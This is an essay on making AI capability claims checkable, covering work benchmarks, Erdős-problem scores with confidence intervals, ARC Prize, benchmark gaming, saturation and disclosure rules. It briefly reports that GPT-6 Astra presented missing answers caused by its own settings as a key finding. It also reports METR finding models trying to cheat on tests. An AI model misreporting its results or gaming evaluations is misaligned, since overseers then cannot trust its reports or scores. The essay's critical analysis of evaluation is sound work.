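METR's tasks are mostly about software, while OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of paid work. Its assignments come from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

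The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

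| Test | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional rates the work as good as a colleague's or better | GPT-5.2: 70.9% of tasks (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | An evaluator rates the whole project as good as the freelancer's or better | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% of projects (2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | The output meets every requirement for an employee's work | None of six models, on any task (November 2026) |

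Claude Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.2 but scored much lower (16% against 71%), so the gap must come mainly from the tasks and the standard used to judge them. A company and a sceptic could both be right if one said that AI matches professionals on most tasks and the other said that it fails on five out of six freelance projects.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% when the test was new to 15.8% about eight months later. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the newer models also had better software around them, so the rise reflects both changes, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor. The Decoder gives the newer score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

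GDPval's main weakness is that its assignments are self-contained. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that such projects leave out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building a client's trust over years. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for partial success, so a model that does nine tenths of a drawing scores the same as one that produces nothing. That scoring is right for measuring how many freelancers a client could do without, but it would badly understate how much time the model saves a freelancer who finishes the drawing herself.

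People also disagree about which jobs to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks can't justify the price of a leading model. Their rival benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. They are promoting their own product, but the choice makes sense for an investor. A labour ministry would want the benchmark to cover clerks and estate agents too.

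### A test on one employer's own work

Epoch AI tried AI models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

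Hong and colleagues say that 65% is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. Some requirements are also much easier than others. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Human researchers at Apple made a similar mistake when they gave models a zero on river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

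Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. But Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test the same month, so a buyer who wants "the best model for real work" has to specify whose work they mean.

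Epoch is a single small research group, so we can't infer much from its results about a hospital or a bank. Its average score is also biased downwards over time. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks models have mastered, the score on the remaining ones could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work. Counting the removed tasks separately would solve this.

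### Six parts of a checkable claim

The results above depend on the model and its software, the tasks, the effort allowed, the people used for comparison and the number of trials. Others can check a claim about capability if the person making it specifies all of these and what would refute it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of open Erdős problems already comes close to this standard.

| Part of the claim | GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems |
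|---|---|
| System and harness | A pre-release GPT-6 Astra in a published harness, with Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet |
| Task population | 68 conjectures, open in August 2026, that Bloom picked as the most interesting and apparently difficult |
| Compute and attempts | One attempt each, up to $300 and 72 hours |
| Comparison group | Four other models under the same rules; no people |
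| Score with uncertainty | 2 of 68, or 2.9%; 95% interval 0.8% to 10.1% |
| What would refute it | An error in the Lean version of a solved problem, an earlier published solution, or repeated failure under the same rules |

Epoch reports the score as 3%. The interval takes a little arithmetic. The formula in most introductory textbooks, with p for the success rate, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, is

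p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 2 of 68 this gives −1.1% to 7.0%, and a model can't solve fewer than no problems. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a formula in 1927 that works much better for small counts:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.0294 and n = 68, the interval is centered at 0.0546 with a margin of 0.0465, so it runs from 0.8% to 10.1%. Astra's rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 120 to one in ten.

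The formula for the interval assumes a random sample of independent problems. Bloom chose these by hand, and seven concern the same sort of number set, so one new idea might solve several at once. The interval is therefore a reasonable guide to another list by Bloom but a poor guide to mathematics in general.

The other four models solved none of the problems, which gives each an interval from 0% to 5.3%, overlapping with Astra's. If Astra and one of the others were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time. Based on the scores alone, Astra's lead could easily be luck.

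Further attempts make it unlikely that Astra succeeded by luck. It solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other models had one try at each problem and failed. Adamczewski and Bloom raised Astra's total to five problems by spending more and trying again. This cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. They kept these results separate from the score because the other models didn't get the same extra spending and attempts.

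A footnote in their paper shows how much the budget matters. OpenAI hadn't announced Astra's prices when the test took place, so the software charged it at its predecessor's rates, which were about half the real ones. Astra solved a third problem in the official run, one Erdős first posed in 1931, but at the real rates it cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom took it off the score because the claim set a limit of $300. Without that limit, readers could keep arguing about whether the right number was two, three or five.

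### "Astra has reached AGI"

When Astra came out, the strongest evidence for this claim was its result on ARC Prize's games. A version that others could check would be:

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's 55 semi-private games. It ran at high reasoning effort in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and the test cost $18,817. At maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

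The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize gives no margin of error, but scores with this harness ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels, which suggests that the result was not due to chance. A low score on new games of the same design would refute any claim that the ability extends beyond these 55 games.

The rewritten claim is impressive, and it doesn't mention AGI because the test can't support a claim of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this definition covers every skill a human can learn, a claim of AGI is easy to refute in principle, by finding one skill that people learn faster, but impossible to confirm.

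The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", is a better basis for a test that could either support a claim or count against it. A tester could take a dated list of paid tasks, weighted by the hours people spend on them, and draw 400 at random. Judges who don't know which is which would compare Astra's work with that of someone who does the job for a living. If Astra did better on 56% of the tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 51% to 61%, which would support the claim. At 44%, the interval would be about 39% to 49%, which would count against it. A result of 51% would be inconclusive because the interval would include 50%.

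Astra would lose every task that needs hands, so it would have to win far more than half of the rest. No one has run this test. Claude Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects and Epoch's results suggest that a leading model of 2026 would fail it, though neither comes from a random sample of jobs. Anyone who thinks plumbing shouldn't count can publish a list without it, and readers will see what that definition of AGI excludes.

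### "This model can reason"

Here the writer has to pick a sense of the word. If it means following a general procedure, the hidden-rule puzzles of Koplow and colleagues provide a claim of the right form:

When it could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next hidden rule in 50 of 50 new puzzles with 127 known rules (95% interval 93% to 100%). Without code, it found the rule in 3 of 100 (1% to 8.5%).

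If Sol with code failed on equally difficult puzzles in a different format, that would count against the claim that it follows the procedure in general. A claim about step-by-step inference would instead need tests of the chain of thought.

"This model can reason" sounds like a fact about the model alone. The longer version of the claim makes it clear that the answer depends on whether the model can run code. It also addresses the problem that LaCroix and colleagues describe, because a company that has defined "reason" in advance can't switch to another meaning when someone objects. But it doesn't settle whether the model reasons as people do, which would require a theory of human reasoning.

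### Gamed targets

When a score brings money or fame, people optimize for the score, as Meta did with its conversational version of Llama 4. Models can also learn to exploit a test. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

The standard way to make a test harder to game is to keep its tasks secret. METR, for example, publishes only about 15% of its tasks. But secrecy also makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and no arrangement fully avoids this conflict. An organisation can hold the tasks and run the test itself, as ARC Prize does, but readers then have to trust that organisation. Epoch's delay in disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath showed that this trust can be misplaced.

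Models can't have learned the answers to open problems from their training data, but this holds only until somebody solves the problems. By 29 October 2026, less than two months after the first results, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's results page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Testers can leave out the solved problems when they test models trained on later data, but the intervals are wider with 51 problems than with 68.

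### Saturation

A test can also become too easy, as ARC-AGI-3 did in less than six months. By May 2026, METR was warning that its set of tasks gave unreliable estimates of time horizons above 16 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that, without a chain of thought, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well.

A dated claim stays true after the test is saturated. Astra's score on ARC Prize's games in September will still be 99.9% in ten years. But the score becomes less useful for comparison with later models, and somebody has to pay for a harder test. When tests stay useful for months and take months to build, outsiders will often lack a good one on launch day.

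Claims about the size of an improvement are harder to check. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark may be a much larger or smaller advance than going from 80% to 90%. Time horizons use a familiar unit, but going from one hour to two needn't be the same advance as going from 20 hours to 40. The six-part claim works for stating what a model does and how often. It can't establish that a model is "twice as capable" or "a huge leap", and I think nobody yet knows how to state those claims so that others could check them.

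### What narrow claims miss

A narrow claim can be accurate about past results and still leave people unprepared for what comes next. Someone who read only the 3% score in early September might have concluded that AI would solve few important Erdős problems for some time. The score was correct, but within two months OpenAI's proofs had made that conclusion look badly mistaken.

An index of many benchmarks shows general progress better than a single benchmark does, but it can hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but in software engineering Astra trails by 164 to 167. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for her job. Companies could publish both the index and its parts, as Epoch does, and say in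 advance which benchmarks count.

Vague enthusiasm is sometimes informative too. Andrej Karpathy's remark that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer was one person's impression, but it was a better guide to 2026 than many careful measurements of older models. Such reports are good reasons to run a test, but a company shouldn't present them as test results.

### Incentives and rules

A company that states exactly what would refute its claim makes the claim easier for critics and competitors to attack. If its rivals keep saying that their models "reason", it may lose attention and gain little. Checking is also slow and expensive. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a tester without early access can't have a figure ready at launch. Early access comes with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary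 of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top of the summary.

Existing rules mostly concern danger. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results. They must give regulators this documentation on request but need not publish it in full. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, including the role of outside evaluators. STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, lists what a company should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. None of these requires a company to define "reasoning" before advertising that its model can reason.

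In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to act against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and it ordered the company to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. The case was possible because Workado had given a figure that others could test. If the company had said its detector "understands" writing, the commission would have found it much harder to prove the claim false, so the law gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording.
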